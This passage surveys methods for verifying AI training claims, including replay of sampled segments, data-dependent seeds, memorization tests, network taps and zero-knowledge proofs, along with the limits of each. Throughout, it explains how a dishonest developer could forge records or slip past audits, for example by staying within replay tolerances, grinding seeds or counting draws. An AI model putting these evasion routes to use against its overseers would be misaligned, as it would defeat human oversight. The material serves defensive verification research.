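|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The ranges cover the three kinds of network, with 45 runs for each. The 49% is 22 of the 45 runs of an image classifier. In 21 of those 22, the ten draws missed every made-up segment. The exact probability of such a miss was 30% per run, so a batch of 45 runs should have about 13 or 14. If the draws were independent, 21 or more would occur by chance in slightly more than 1% of such batches.

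The remaining run passed even though the verifier replayed a partly false segment. The scientist had computed the first 35 of the segment's 50 steps and skipped the rest, which gave an error of 0.58, below the limit of 0.65. The formula doesn't cover this case, because it applies only if the verifier recognizes every false segment it replays.

Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mostly because of the reference run. Replaying ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. Replay alone did as well as the full method in these tests, so a verifier could probably save most of that time by setting the limit from a short honest run, as OVIG does.

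### Draws that come too early

SciCheck has a weakness, which Nguyen and colleagues themselves point out. If the verifier draws a fixed total of ten segments and announces them epoch by epoch, the scientist can count them. After the tenth, the scientist knows that nobody will check the rest of the run and can make it up without risk. The limit in the table then no longer applies.

In a run of 25 epochs, about 1.8 epochs, or 7% of the run, remain on average after the tenth draw. A luckier scientist might see nine draws fall in the first ten epochs, leaving only one check for the other 15. Each draw comes after the scientist has committed to that epoch, so it reveals nothing useful about it, but it does show how many checks are left for epochs the scientist hasn't yet committed to.

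One solution is to wait until the scientist has committed to the whole run, as OVIG does, but then the scientist has to keep every checkpoint. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding separately for each segment whether to check it. With 100 segments and a 10% chance for each, the verifier still checks ten on average, but earlier draws say nothing about later ones. The table shows the probability that a false run passes:

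| Made-up segments out of 100 | Ten draws after the full commitment | Separate 10% draw for each segment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.0% | 34.9% |
| 30 | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| 50 | 0.06% | 0.5% |

Separate draws are somewhat weaker because the verifier sometimes checks fewer than ten segments. But the numbers in the last column remain valid even if the scientist sees the draws for each epoch before starting the next one.

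The experiments tested neither rule with a real ledger. The program drew all ten segments at the start of each run, and the simulated cheaters ignored the draws. This setup can measure how often random replay finds a false segment, but it doesn't test a scientist who waits for the last draw. The protocol as described doesn't link the segments into a chain that ends at the submitted model, though Nguyen and colleagues explain how the committed hashes would make that possible.

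### Choosing suspicious steps

If only one segment of a training run is false, replaying random segments will rarely find it. In SciCheck's experiments, the chance would have been between 1.5% and 12%. An auditor can try to raise that chance by checking segments where the training records seem unusual.

Xia and colleagues rank the training steps by how much the reported error changed and how far the weights moved. The auditor draws some steps from the top of the ranking and the rest from the remaining steps. The provider commits to the records before the draw, so it can't change them afterward.

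The benefit depends on the kind of cheating. In fine-tuning runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, the top group contained 9 of 15 steps with a false learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. In two tests with false learning rates on a smaller model, the ranking cut the audit time needed for a 90% chance of selecting a false step by 49% and 67%. For skipped updates, the audit took 38% longer than with purely random draws. Xia and colleagues also used their knowledge of the attacks to decide how many steps to check, which a real auditor couldn't do. Their prototype drew its own random numbers after the commitment instead of using a public beacon.

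A provider who knows the ranking rule can report smooth, ordinary values for its false steps. Replay would expose the false values, but only if the auditor selects those steps, so the auditor still needs to choose some steps purely at random.

### What a tolerance lets through

A tolerance lets through any deviation small enough to look like a rounding difference. How large a deviation can pass depends on what the auditor measures. SciCheck's limit for the image classifier ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's reference run. At 0.84, a segment could pass even if its committed end weights were off by 84% of the distance the weights had moved.

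Su and colleagues tested a cheater who knows the limits and stays just within them, adding a small push toward a chosen wrong answer at every step. Without any check, the attack changed the answer for 86 of 100 selected examples on Qwen3-4B. With OVIG's limits, it changed none. A simpler test, which like the earlier method Proof-of-Learning measures only the distance between two sets of weights, stopped the attack when segments were one step long but failed to stop any attack when they were 2,000 steps long. Differences between honest runs grow over a long segment, so the limit has to grow with them.

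These results are good evidence against this kind of push, but the cheater followed one strategy for only 100 steps. A longer attack could exploit the auditor's tolerance, which applies to each segment separately. Every replay starts from the provider's own checkpoint, so a deviation that passes becomes part of the next starting point. Rounding errors tend to point in different directions and partly cancel out, while a cheater can push in the same direction every time. Over 500 segments, equal pushes in one direction add up to 500 times a single push, compared with about 22 times for random directions. Further training may shrink or enlarge the total, and checking more segments won't expose the cheating if each one passes.

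## Does a passed replay prove where the model came from?

A passed replay shows that the committed starting point, data and training rules lead to the committed end of a segment. It doesn't show that the developer produced the model that way, because a different history can end in the same weights.

Suppose a model has one weight, and each training step moves it halfway toward the next example. A developer starts at 0 and trains on the examples 4 and 6, so the weight moves to 2 and then to 4. The developer could instead claim that it trained on 8 and 4. From 0, these examples move the weight to 4 and keep it there. An auditor who replays every step of this false history finds no error, although the developer never used the 8.

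*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) separates two requirements. Faithfulness means that the auditor can detect checkpoints that didn't come from training on the stated data. Uniqueness means that the developer can't find other data that would lead to the same final weights through honest training. Replay tests faithfulness, but the history with 8 and 4 violates uniqueness.

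### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed replay mainly as a way to settle who owns a model. A thief may have the final weights but not the record of how training reached them, so the owner can prove its work by producing that record. The trainer keeps a log of the following:

- the weights after every k steps
- the positions in the data set of the examples in each batch, with a hash of those examples
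- the learning rate and other settings

The trainer encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The trainer can keep the examples private until a dispute arises.

The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the trainer claims they were fresh random numbers, a statistical test compares them with the distribution the trainer named. One image classifier failed this test after seven training steps on average, and another failed after a single step. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own log, and so on back to a random start. Each log adds a chance that an honest owner fails. If each of five logs passes 99% of the time, all five pass only 95% of the time.

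The verifier then replays the segments in each epoch where the weights moved furthest. This rule targets a forger who joins two short honest runs, one from a random start and one from the stolen model. The only false step is the jump between the two runs, which is large. In tests with 200 epochs of 390 steps, replaying the largest update in each epoch would have found the jump, while replaying 200 random steps would have found it with a probability of 1/390. Jia and colleagues point out that the rule can fail if the forger knows how many updates the verifier will replay, and they suggest adding some random checks.

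They also claimed that forging a log takes at least as much computation as training. To work backward from the final weights, a forger has to find earlier weights from which a training step leads to the current ones, and testing even one candidate takes about as much work as a training step. Larger backward steps would save work, but in their experiments the errors soon became too big. They proved that the number of possible training paths grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a forger has virtually no chance of recovering the original path by luck. But a forger needs only some path that passes, and for that case they offered a conjecture that covers only one family of numerical methods.

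Later researchers produced passing logs more cheaply, and Choi and colleagues describe several successful attacks on the original scheme.

The claim would not have been enough for an audit of training data anyway. A thief gains nothing from a forgery that takes more work than training, but a developer hiding forbidden data might do the extra work. The developer also has the original log to start from. Choi and colleagues therefore define a harder goal, proof of training data, which has to hold even if the forger uses far more computation than the training run did. They test their protocol against particular attacks but don't prove that it meets this goal.

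### Chaining the segments

One fix is OVIG's chain of saved states, which ends at the delivered model. A developer who joins two runs then has to commit to a false segment between them, but replaying two of 18 segments at random finds it only 11% of the time. The chain also doesn't catch the false history with 8 and 4, because every segment in it is correct.

### Seeds that the developer can't choose freely

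From a starting weight of 0, the false history works only in one order. If the examples came as 4 and then 8, the weight would move to 2 and then to 5. The developer could still make that order work by claiming a starting weight of −4, from which the same examples lead to 0 and then to 4. An auditor therefore has to prevent the developer from choosing either the order or the starting weights.

Choi and colleagues do this with a seed that depends on the data:

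```
seed = H(H(d1), H(d2), ..., H(dn), r)
```

Here d1 to dn are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. A public generator turns the seed into the starting weights and the data order. The developer holds out the last examples in that order from training for later tests. An auditor can recompute the seed from the hashes of the examples.

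Changing one character in one document now changes the starting weights and reshuffles all the training examples. The developer can't design its data for a particular order, because it doesn't learn the order until the data are final. Half of all seeds give the order a forger wants when there are two examples, but only about one in 2.4 billion billion does when there are 20.

The training seed is a second use of public randomness. It replaces random choices the developer would otherwise make, so it has to come after the developer has chosen the data but before training starts. The audit seed has to come after training because it decides what the auditor checks. Both seeds can be public as soon as they exist.

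Because the training seed comes from a hash, the developer can still grind. Varying the number r alone allows about 4.3 billion attempts, which is too few to find one particular order of a large data set but enough for more modest aims. Getting a certain document into the last 1% of training takes about 100 attempts on average, and getting three chosen documents there takes about a million.

A beacon value published after the developer commits to the data could replace r, so that each registered run gets only one draw. It would also help to date the run. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest making a computation depend on a value from the verifier to show that the results didn't exist before that value did.

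The method needs a complete data set before training begins, so it doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its data as it trains. If the data arrive in large batches, the developer can compute a new seed for each batch.

### Is a second history impossible?

The auditor can recompute the seed and the starting weights, so a wrong value for either always fails the check. If the hash function behaves like a random oracle, the developer can influence the seed only by trial and error. Neither fact rules out a second training history. Choi and colleagues argue informally that none exists.

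Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change what the network computes, and a layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000! possible orders, a number with more than 2,500 digits. Reordering them before training gives the same result as reordering them afterward, so a random start is equally likely to end in any of these versions of the network. If the versions lie far apart, a given seed has almost no chance of leading to weights close to the delivered model's.

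The argument fails if the versions aren't far apart. Linear models end training with nearly the same weights from almost any starting point. In the one-weight example, each step halves the influence of the starting value, so after 20 steps less than a millionth of it remains. Choi and colleagues leave open which conditions would rule out such cases in large networks.

The defense also assumes that nobody can construct examples that push a model in a chosen direction regardless of its current weights. No such method is known. As a precaution, Baker and colleagues suggest sampling gradients from the run and checking that most of them aren't nearly the same.

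### The memorization test

A developer could compute the correct seed and then make up some of the checkpoints, hoping that the auditor won't replay those segments. Choi and colleagues look for this with a test that takes little enough computation to run on every segment. It uses the loss, a number that is higher the worse a model predicts an example:

```
memorization = average loss on held-out examples − loss on this example
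```

Suppose that before training on a segment, a model's average held-out loss is 3.0 and its loss on a document in that segment is also 3.0, so the document's memorization is 0. After training on the segment, the held-out loss is 2.9 and the document's loss is 2.7, so its memorization is 0.2. In an honest run, the average memorization of a segment's examples peaks at the checkpoint right after that segment and then slowly falls.

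The auditor can use this peak to check the data order. It samples, say, 100 examples that the seed assigned to a segment and counts how many show a larger rise in memorization than the median for the whole training set. If the developer had used an unrelated order, about 50 would, and the probability of 70 or more would be about 1 in 25,000.

A similar comparison limits how much of the data the developer can have skipped. The auditor picks the level of memorization rise that 10% of held-out examples fall below. Suppose that 1% of the examples in an honestly trained segment fall below it. If the developer skipped half the segment, the skipped half behaves like held-out data, and the share below that level becomes 0.5 · 1% + 0.5 · 10% = 5.5%. The auditor, who sees only the 5.5%, divides it by 10% and concludes that the developer skipped at most about 55%. An honest segment would give a limit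 of 10%, so a high limit is a reason to replay the segment but not proof of cheating. The calculation assumes that the developer skipped examples at random.

### What the experiments found

Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens (pieces of words) of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments. They also examined public checkpoints of three Pythia language models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, whose developers had published the exact data order. Then they simulated false records with GPT-2:

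| What the developer did | Memorization test | Change in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Joined two runs after the ninth checkpoint | Memorization of earlier segments breaks off | Abrupt jump |
| Invented checkpoints between the fifth and the last by averaging | Expected peaks are missing | Jump split into smaller ones |
| Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data | Limit on skipped data rises above that of an honest segment | Not tested separately |
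| Added 50% more web text or 5% computer code to one segment | Shows nothing | Larger than in nearby segments |

The test for skipped data can't find added data because the auditor doesn't know which examples to try. But added data makes the weights change more, which can point the auditor to the segment where it was used. Replaying that segment then gives weights that differ from the developer's. If the developer removes the same amount of declared data to keep the change small, the test may reveal the removal.

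A 1% sample of the data was enough for these memorization tests. The full procedure calculates four losses for each sampled example, and each loss takes about a third as much computation as a training step. Testing every segment therefore adds about 4 · 1% / 3, or 1.3%, to the computation of the original run, not counting replays.

A developer can add a modest amount of extra data to a few segments without failing any of the tests. Choi and colleagues say their protocol therefore can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. It also misses very small changes to the weights, and a developer might hide larger changes by misreporting the learning rate. The researchers didn't test combinations of attacks that might defeat several checks at once.

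The memorization effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, but the largest model tested had only 1 billion parameters. The effect also weakened toward the end of training. At the last 18 checkpoints, it was hard to see in the smallest Pythia model but still clear in the largest. These results support using the test to choose segments for replay, but they are weak evidence that it would catch a developer who knows the test and trains forged checkpoints to pass it.

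Two years later, Baker and colleagues called the random start and data order powerful defenses because they break any attack that depends on a carefully arranged sequence of examples. But they noted that experimental tests of the methods had been limited. They assessed the proposal without replicating it, and RAND published their assessment before formal peer review.

### More constraints on the record

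Baker and colleagues combine random replay with a list of constraints meant to rule out false histories. They favor quick tests of every segment to guard against joined runs. The table lists some of their constraints and adds one more, the chain of segments.

| Constraint | Where the auditor can check it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Each segment starts where the last one ended | Every segment | Security of the hash |
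| The starting weights come from the seed | Once, at the start | Exact recomputation, but only an informal argument for uniqueness |
| The data order comes from the seed | Every segment, on a sample | Statistical test based on experiments |
| The latest data show the most memorization | Every segment, on a sample | Experiments |
| The weights don't jump abruptly | Every segment | Experiments |
| The losses follow scaling laws | Every checkpoint | Rough trends from other training runs |
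| Activations and optimizer states match | Replayed segments only | Direct comparison within a tolerance |
| The code has the form of gradient descent | Once, for the whole program | Inspection of the code |

Scaling laws describe how loss usually falls as developers use more data and computation. They are imprecise, so a small deviation from them isn't evidence of fraud. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which constraints together would rule out every false record. Another constraint is a limit on how much computing power the developer could have used for a forgery, but establishing that limit requires evidence from outside the record.

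Checking the code matters because the auditor normally replays the developer's own program. A dishonest program could copy prepared weights out of its "data" instead of computing gradients, and the replay would still match. Choi and colleagues didn't explicitly address this kind of attack, but Baker and colleagues think the random start, the random order and the memorization test might stop it.

As a more direct defense, Baker and colleagues propose splitting the program into separate functions that the auditor connects itself. One function computes the loss from a batch and the current weights, and another computes the gradient. A third updates the weights:

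```
new weights = old weights + u(gradients so far)
```

The rule u has no access to the training data, and the auditor can require it to be short, for example under 10,000 characters of code. The auditor can also recompute the gradient with a function it trusts. The main places left to hide something are the model and its loss function, so the auditor can focus on inspecting those.

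## What would frontier-scale checks require?

A random challenge can test only what the developer has committed to. Suppose a developer commits to a training run of 1,000 segments and uses the same computers to train a second model that it never mentions. Even replaying all 1,000 segments wouldn't reveal the second model, because its training isn't part of the commitment. To check a claim such as "we trained no other model" or "we used no more than this much computing power", the auditor needs evidence that the record is complete, and the developer can't be the only source of that evidence.

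In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that firmware on each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which declared training run had produced each snapshot. If a secret run left snapshots on 1% of a company's chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those chips. Shavit also wanted authorities to track chip sales, since inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.

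This plan needs firmware that the developer can't alter. More recent proposals watch the cables between the computers instead.

### Network taps

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes such a system for an agreement between rival states, assuming that neither trusts the other's chips or software. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its author, Cankaya, asks outside experts to point out mistakes.

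The prover's servers stand inside a guarded perimeter and communicate with the outside only through monitored optical cables. A network tap on each cable copies the traffic:

1. The tap hashes the data in small groups of packets, without interpreting the contents. Nobody can reprogram it.
2. It sends the signed hashes out through a glass splitter, so the prover and the verifier receive the same signal.
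3. The prover computes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap isn't sending anything else.
4. The prover keeps the traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce it, and writes a manifest that says which hashes belong to which job.

In the protocols for replaying a training run, the developer makes the commitments and can leave things out. Here the verifier's tap makes them by hashing all the traffic that passes. The data leaving the servers should follow entirely from the data that went in and the jobs in the manifest. If a developer secretly trained a second model and copied the weights out, the tap would have hashed traffic that doesn't match any declared job.

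Training is harder to monitor this way than answering customers' requests. For requests, a perimeter can contain just a few hundred chips, and little more than text has to cross it. In training, all the chips working on a model constantly exchange gradients, so either the perimeter has to enclose as much as the whole cluster, or the taps have to handle the traffic inside the cluster. That traffic is so heavy that the taps could probably record only random samples.

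Taps show that a record is complete, but only for the facilities that have them. A state could hide an entire data center that has no taps, so tracking chips would still be necessary.

### Evaluation in an isolated room

The verifier can challenge any of the hashes later, for as long as the prover keeps the data. The prover's confidential data never leave its facility:

1. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends its selection through a one-way link.
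2. The prover feeds the matching traffic into an isolated group of computers, along with the manifest entries and the details needed for an exact replay.
3. At least three computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, check the data against the hashes and repeat the computation.
4. If the computers agree, a short result leaves the room. If nothing is wrong, it can consist of the challenged hashes alone.

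A prover who can't produce data that match a hash fails the challenge. If the replay gives a different result, or the three computers disagree, the parties have to investigate.

Even a failure can leak information. The verifier could rig its computer to give a wrong answer whenever the prover's model has a certain feature, and then learn from the missing result that the model has it. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on how many failures they will tolerate.

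Replaying a large model takes fast chips that neither side can fully inspect. A compromised chip that received the claimed output could return it instead of computing it, so the verifier gives the chips only the inputs and keeps the claimed output on a small device it trusts.

The design relies on guards as well as cryptography. The parties continuously monitor who enters the building, how the taps are connected, and whether the servers emit suspicious radio or sound signals. They also remove optical parts at random for inspection. These measures are meant to keep hidden communication below a few thousand bits per second, since stopping it entirely is much harder. Like Aumann and Lindell's protocols, the system is designed to deter cheaters who don't want to be caught.

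If zero-knowledge proofs become fast enough, they could replace the isolated room. Cankaya considers 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. At zkLLM's speed on a 13-billion-parameter model, 100 additional chips could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen answers. If all of them pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules, but that could still mean almost 5 million requests a day.

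### Random numbers with a deadline

The verifier can also send the prover a nonce, a random number for one-time use, while the servers are running. One purpose is to distinguish models that give the same answer. Suppose three activations inside a model are 3, 5 and 2, and the verifier sends the numbers 4, 1 and 7. The prover records 4·3 + 1·5 + 7·2 = 31. A slightly different model with activations 3, 4 and 2 would give 30, even if it produced the same text. The prover can see the numbers once they arrive but must not know them earlier, as with the random column in Freivalds' check.

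A related test checks for hidden jobs. The verifier fills a server's entire memory with random data, then asks for the values at random positions. A server that deleted some of the data to make room for another job has to fetch the missing values from another machine. Reading local memory takes about 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, while a request to another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds. The verifier sets a deadline too short for such a request, so it can ask its questions openly.

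Filling the working memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, and filling their disks takes hours. Cankaya knows of no experiment that has used network response times to distinguish one server's memory from another's.

### Can a whole fleet compute deterministically?

One reader of the draft objected that exact replay would be a huge and permanent burden. Every part of the system has to be deterministic, including the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips, the compiler and the data pipeline. A single exception breaks the replay, and any software update can introduce one. Some of the code belongs to chip makers, so the developer can't fix it. The burden falls on honest projects as well as dishonest ones, which gives everyone a reason to move important work to unmonitored computers.

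Cankaya replied that common software for answering requests already gives identical results when rerun under fixed conditions. According to the draft, the replay can run on different hardware and mainly requires the order of the additions, which follows from details such as the original chip type, the software version and the number of requests processed together.

The reader accepted this for answering requests but not for training, where each step depends on the state left by the previous one. An auditor can still sample training steps by starting from a complete checkpoint, as in OVIG. DeepSeek-V4's deterministic training software also shows that a large developer can meet the requirement. But meeting it in one developer's software is much easier than in every training program on every monitored machine, and nobody has shown that a fleet could keep meeting it through years of updates.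 Cankaya suggested starting with the checks on answers and auditing finished models until training checks are ready.

### Proving a run without revealing it

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, describes a system that combines network taps with zero-knowledge proofs to check the training of large language models from scratch. The developer would prove that sampled parts of the training run followed the declared procedure, without showing the auditor the weights, the data or the model's design.

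The system ties each proof to three anchors:

| Anchor | Who produces it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the training specification, the starting weights and the data set | Developer | Before training |
| Hashes of the traffic between servers | The auditor's tap, or a network card with certified firmware | During training |
| Merkle roots of values computed inside the model | Developer | At every training step |

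Without the tap, all the commitments would come from the developer. It could then use its chips for something else and commit to a consistent run that never took place.

The audit follows the pattern of a sealed seed:

1. Before training, the auditor publishes a commitment to a secret audit seed.
2. During training, the developer publishes Merkle roots for six lists of values in every layer and links them in a chain of hashes.
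3. After training, the auditor signs the last link. This freezes the record.
4. The auditor opens the seed, which determines the steps, layers and entries to check.
5. The developer reruns the selected parts and proves that the results match the frozen roots.

The auditor could still leak the seed during training. A beacon value drawn after the freeze would remove that risk, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow one in a variant of the protocol.

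Waiting until the end of the run also takes a lot of storage. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, so saving the weights from the last 100 steps would take about 81 terabytes, and saving them from 100,000 steps would take about 81 petabytes. The developer could instead save occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps between them. The variant divides the run into windows, each with its own seed or beacon value, so that the developer can delete old data after each audit. If the developer can't open a selected value, it fails the audit, and the auditor doesn't draw a replacement.

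### Three types of proof

The genesis proof comes before the main run. After the developer commits to its data and starting weights, the auditor picks random training examples. The developer runs one complete training step on them and proves that it followed the specification. This shows that the committed specification describes a program the developer can run.

Step proofs cover randomly chosen parts of the run itself. A proof can check a single operation, a layer or a complete step. It also checks that each layer's output is the next layer's input and, if those values traveled between servers, that they match the traffic the tap recorded.

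The developer can also commit in advance to limits, such as a maximum amount of computation. These commitments are called ex-ante attestations. Each step proof then includes a running total:

```
total after this step = total before it + computation in this step
total after this step ≤ committed limit
```

For example, if every step takes 9·10^19 operations, a run of 100,000 steps takes 9·10^24, below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

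A running total can't include steps the developer doesn't declare. The auditor has to use the tap to find those, by counting the data exchanges that the servers make in every step. Other ways to hide computation leave traces in the commitments. If the developer trained on twice as much data as it declared, half the inputs would be missing from the committed data set, and seven random checks would find at least one missing input 99% of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking only whether the developer stayed within a computation limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

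The taps don't capture traffic between chips in the same server. Matching the captured traffic to the model's values is also an unsolved problem, because the order of the bytes on the cable depends on the settings of the communication software.

### How small a change can get through?

For each matrix product it checks, the auditor selects 4,605 random entries, and the proof recomputes them. If 1% of the entries are false, the probability of missing them all is 0.99^4,605, or about 1 in 10^20. This figure is correct, but it falls apart for smaller changes:

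| False entries | Chance that 4,605 samples miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 1 in 10^20 |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 63% |
| One in 100 million | 99.995% |

Matrix products in the Llama example can have more than 100 million entries, and some that produce gradients have more than 800 million. A random sample of 4,605 entries from a list of 100 million has about a 0.005% chance of catching a single altered entry.

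The same limit applies to whole steps. If 1% of the steps are false, checking 1,000 random steps misses all of the false ones about once in 23,000 audits. If only one step in a run of 100,000 is false, the same check misses it 99% of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this and call their protocol "detection-grade".

### Why not use Freivalds' check?

Freivalds' check would test all the entries at once, but it can reject honest results when the computer rounds. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits. Let A be the number 1.1 and B the row (1.3, 1.3). Each product is 1.43, which rounds to 1.4, so the honest result is C = (1.4, 1.4). With r = (1,1), Cr is 2.8. But Br is 2.6, and the computer rounds 1.1 · 2.6 = 2.86 to 2.9, so the two sides don't match and the check fails.

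If the auditor accepts differences of up to 0.1, the honest result passes, but so does the false result (1.5, 1.4), whatever r is. A large error such as (1.4, 5.0) still fails for half of the possible draws.

In 2025, Dor Bitan and colleagues published a version of the sumcheck protocol that tolerates limited approximation error, which might make such a test possible for the rounded numbers used in training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a method of this kind could reduce the resources needed for the largest part of their proofs by a factor of 10 to 100. Such a method could also find a single false entry that random samples would almost certainly miss, provided the error exceeds the tolerance.

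The developer still needs a commitment scheme that stays secure when the checks are only approximate, and the checks need a tolerance wide enough for honest rounding but too narrow for useful cheating. Until both exist, the proof has to recompute each sampled entry with exactly the same rounding as the chip, which can take more than 16,000 multiplications per entry.

### Has anyone proved a training step?

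Backpropagation is the part of training that calculates the gradient by working backward through the network. Researchers have demonstrated zero-knowledge proofs of backpropagation for models with more than a million parameters. Kaizen, a proof system published in 2024, covers training steps for an image classifier with about 10 million parameters. VeriLoRA proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update for fine-tuning models with up to 13 billion parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite VeriLoRA in their preprint, but they also write at one point that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with at least a million parameters, which is wrong as a general statement.

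Both systems use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole number of small units, such as thousandths, so additions are exact and their order doesn't matter. Chips normally train large models with rounded floating-point numbers, so a fixed-point proof covers a slightly different computation from the one the chips ran. VeriLoRA also updates only a small set of added weights.

Elsewhere, the preprint makes the narrower and more defensible claim that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use. The researchers call producing such a proof the riskiest part of their plan, because a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

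Existing systems may already be useful for fine-tuning. VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of its largest model on a single A100 chip, so proving 1,000 randomly selected steps would take about three days. The developer would have to fine-tune in fixed-point arithmetic, or the auditor would have to accept small differences between the proof and the real run.

### What the estimates leave out

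Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their system would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run. Only one part of this comes from a measurement of training:

| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic computation | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight chips |
| Hashing values during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate that assumes optimized software |
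| Storing recent weights | less than 0.1% | Estimate |
| Proving sampled parts | 0.33% | Estimate for a mixture of small and large checks |

The overhead of deterministic computation rose with the length of the training texts, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192. The measurement didn't include tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting each layer among several chips. Deterministic communication is much slower with tensor parallelism. The estimate also leaves out the taps.

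The 0.33% for proofs pays for only ten complete steps. If 1% of all steps were false, there would be a 90% chance that none of the ten was false. The plan also includes 10,000 checks of single operations, which would easily catch a developer who falsified everything in the false steps. But if the developer falsified only one of the 126 layers in each false step, the 10,000 checks would have a 55% chance of hitting at least one false layer, and a check that hit one could still miss the false operation. Proving 1,000 complete steps would be much safer, but at $14,000 each they would cost $14 million, or 14% of the training budget.

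Even the $14,000 estimate may be too low, because it assumes that a step processes 2,048 tokens. Large training runs combine many batches of that size before they update the weights, so each entry of the gradient is a sum over all of them. With 1,000 batches, recomputing one entry takes about 2 million multiplications instead of 2,048, unless the proof can check the batches separately.

Hardware errors could also make an honest developer fail an audit. A chip produces a wrong value without reporting a fault about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 hours of operation, so a run that takes 10 million chip-hours would contain 100 to 1,000 such errors. If 100 errors fell in different steps of a 100,000-step run, an audit of 1,000 random steps would include at least one of them 63% of the time. An honest developer who reran that step would get different values, which wouldn't match the committed roots.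 If the auditor excused every such failure, a cheater could also blame a chip error.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, or mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. Of the 13 open problems they list, the most urgent are proving backpropagation, finding a faster deterministic method for the model's attention layers, and matching network traffic to the model's values. The first version excludes reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many of today's most capable models depend on at least one of these, so 36 months is an optimistic estimate for a system that could check a typical frontier run.

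### What auditors will check now

There is no public evidence that anyone has checked a frontier training run in this way. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote that no technical method existed for checking developers' claims about such runs and that regulators relied on the developers' own reports. Open-1B, which anyone can replay, is far smaller than a frontier model.

External auditors will soon start work at several leading companies, but their task is different. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. At a December 3 meeting, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, CNA reports. They are also to announce by then how they will introduce internal controls that monitor their models' alignment and keep the models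 from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by January 31, 2027.

According to *Trump's AI Accord* (Mondaq), the auditors are to assess whether each company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The accord is voluntary, imposes no penalties and sets no detailed technical standards for the audits. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, though the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards.

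The published terms don't require a company to commit to its training data or checkpoints, or to let anyone draw random segments for replay. An auditor could still ask for this, but would have to do so before a run begins. Hashes published after training can stop a developer from changing its files later, but they can't show that the files existed during training.

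## Which training claims still need hidden values?

Auditors can check most claims about training without keeping a lasting secret. They need values that the developer can't predict before it commits, but they can publish those values afterward. Lasting secrets are useful mainly for testing what a model can do, because good test questions take a lot of work to write and auditors want to reuse them.

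| Claim | What the developer commits to | What the auditor draws | What has to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| It followed the stated procedure | Training rules, data and checkpoints | Segments to replay | Nothing after the draw |
| It used the stated data | Data set, before training | Training seed, then segments and examples to check | Nothing after each draw |
| It didn't use certain data | Data set and checkpoints | Segments to replay | Nothing after the draw, unless someone planted markers in the data |
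| It stayed within a computing limit | Log of every job on its chips | Jobs to rerun | Nothing after the draw |
| It trained no other model | No commitment covers this | Chips or network traffic to inspect | The choice of targets, until the inspection |
| Its model has or lacks an ability | Final weights and the settings for running them | Test questions | The questions, until the commitment, or longer if the auditor reuses them |

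### Why negative claims are harder

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an unequal burden of proof. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to show that it lacks one, it may have to provide many kinds of evidence, because the capability could exist somewhere the verifier hasn't looked.

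Claims about data have the same problem. If a developer publishes the hash of every document in its data set, a book publisher can hash its own book and search the whole list, without any random draw. But the hash won't match if the developer's copy differs by a single comma, and the list doesn't cover any documents the developer used but didn't declare. Replay can expose an undeclared document only if the auditor happens to pick a segment where the developer used it.

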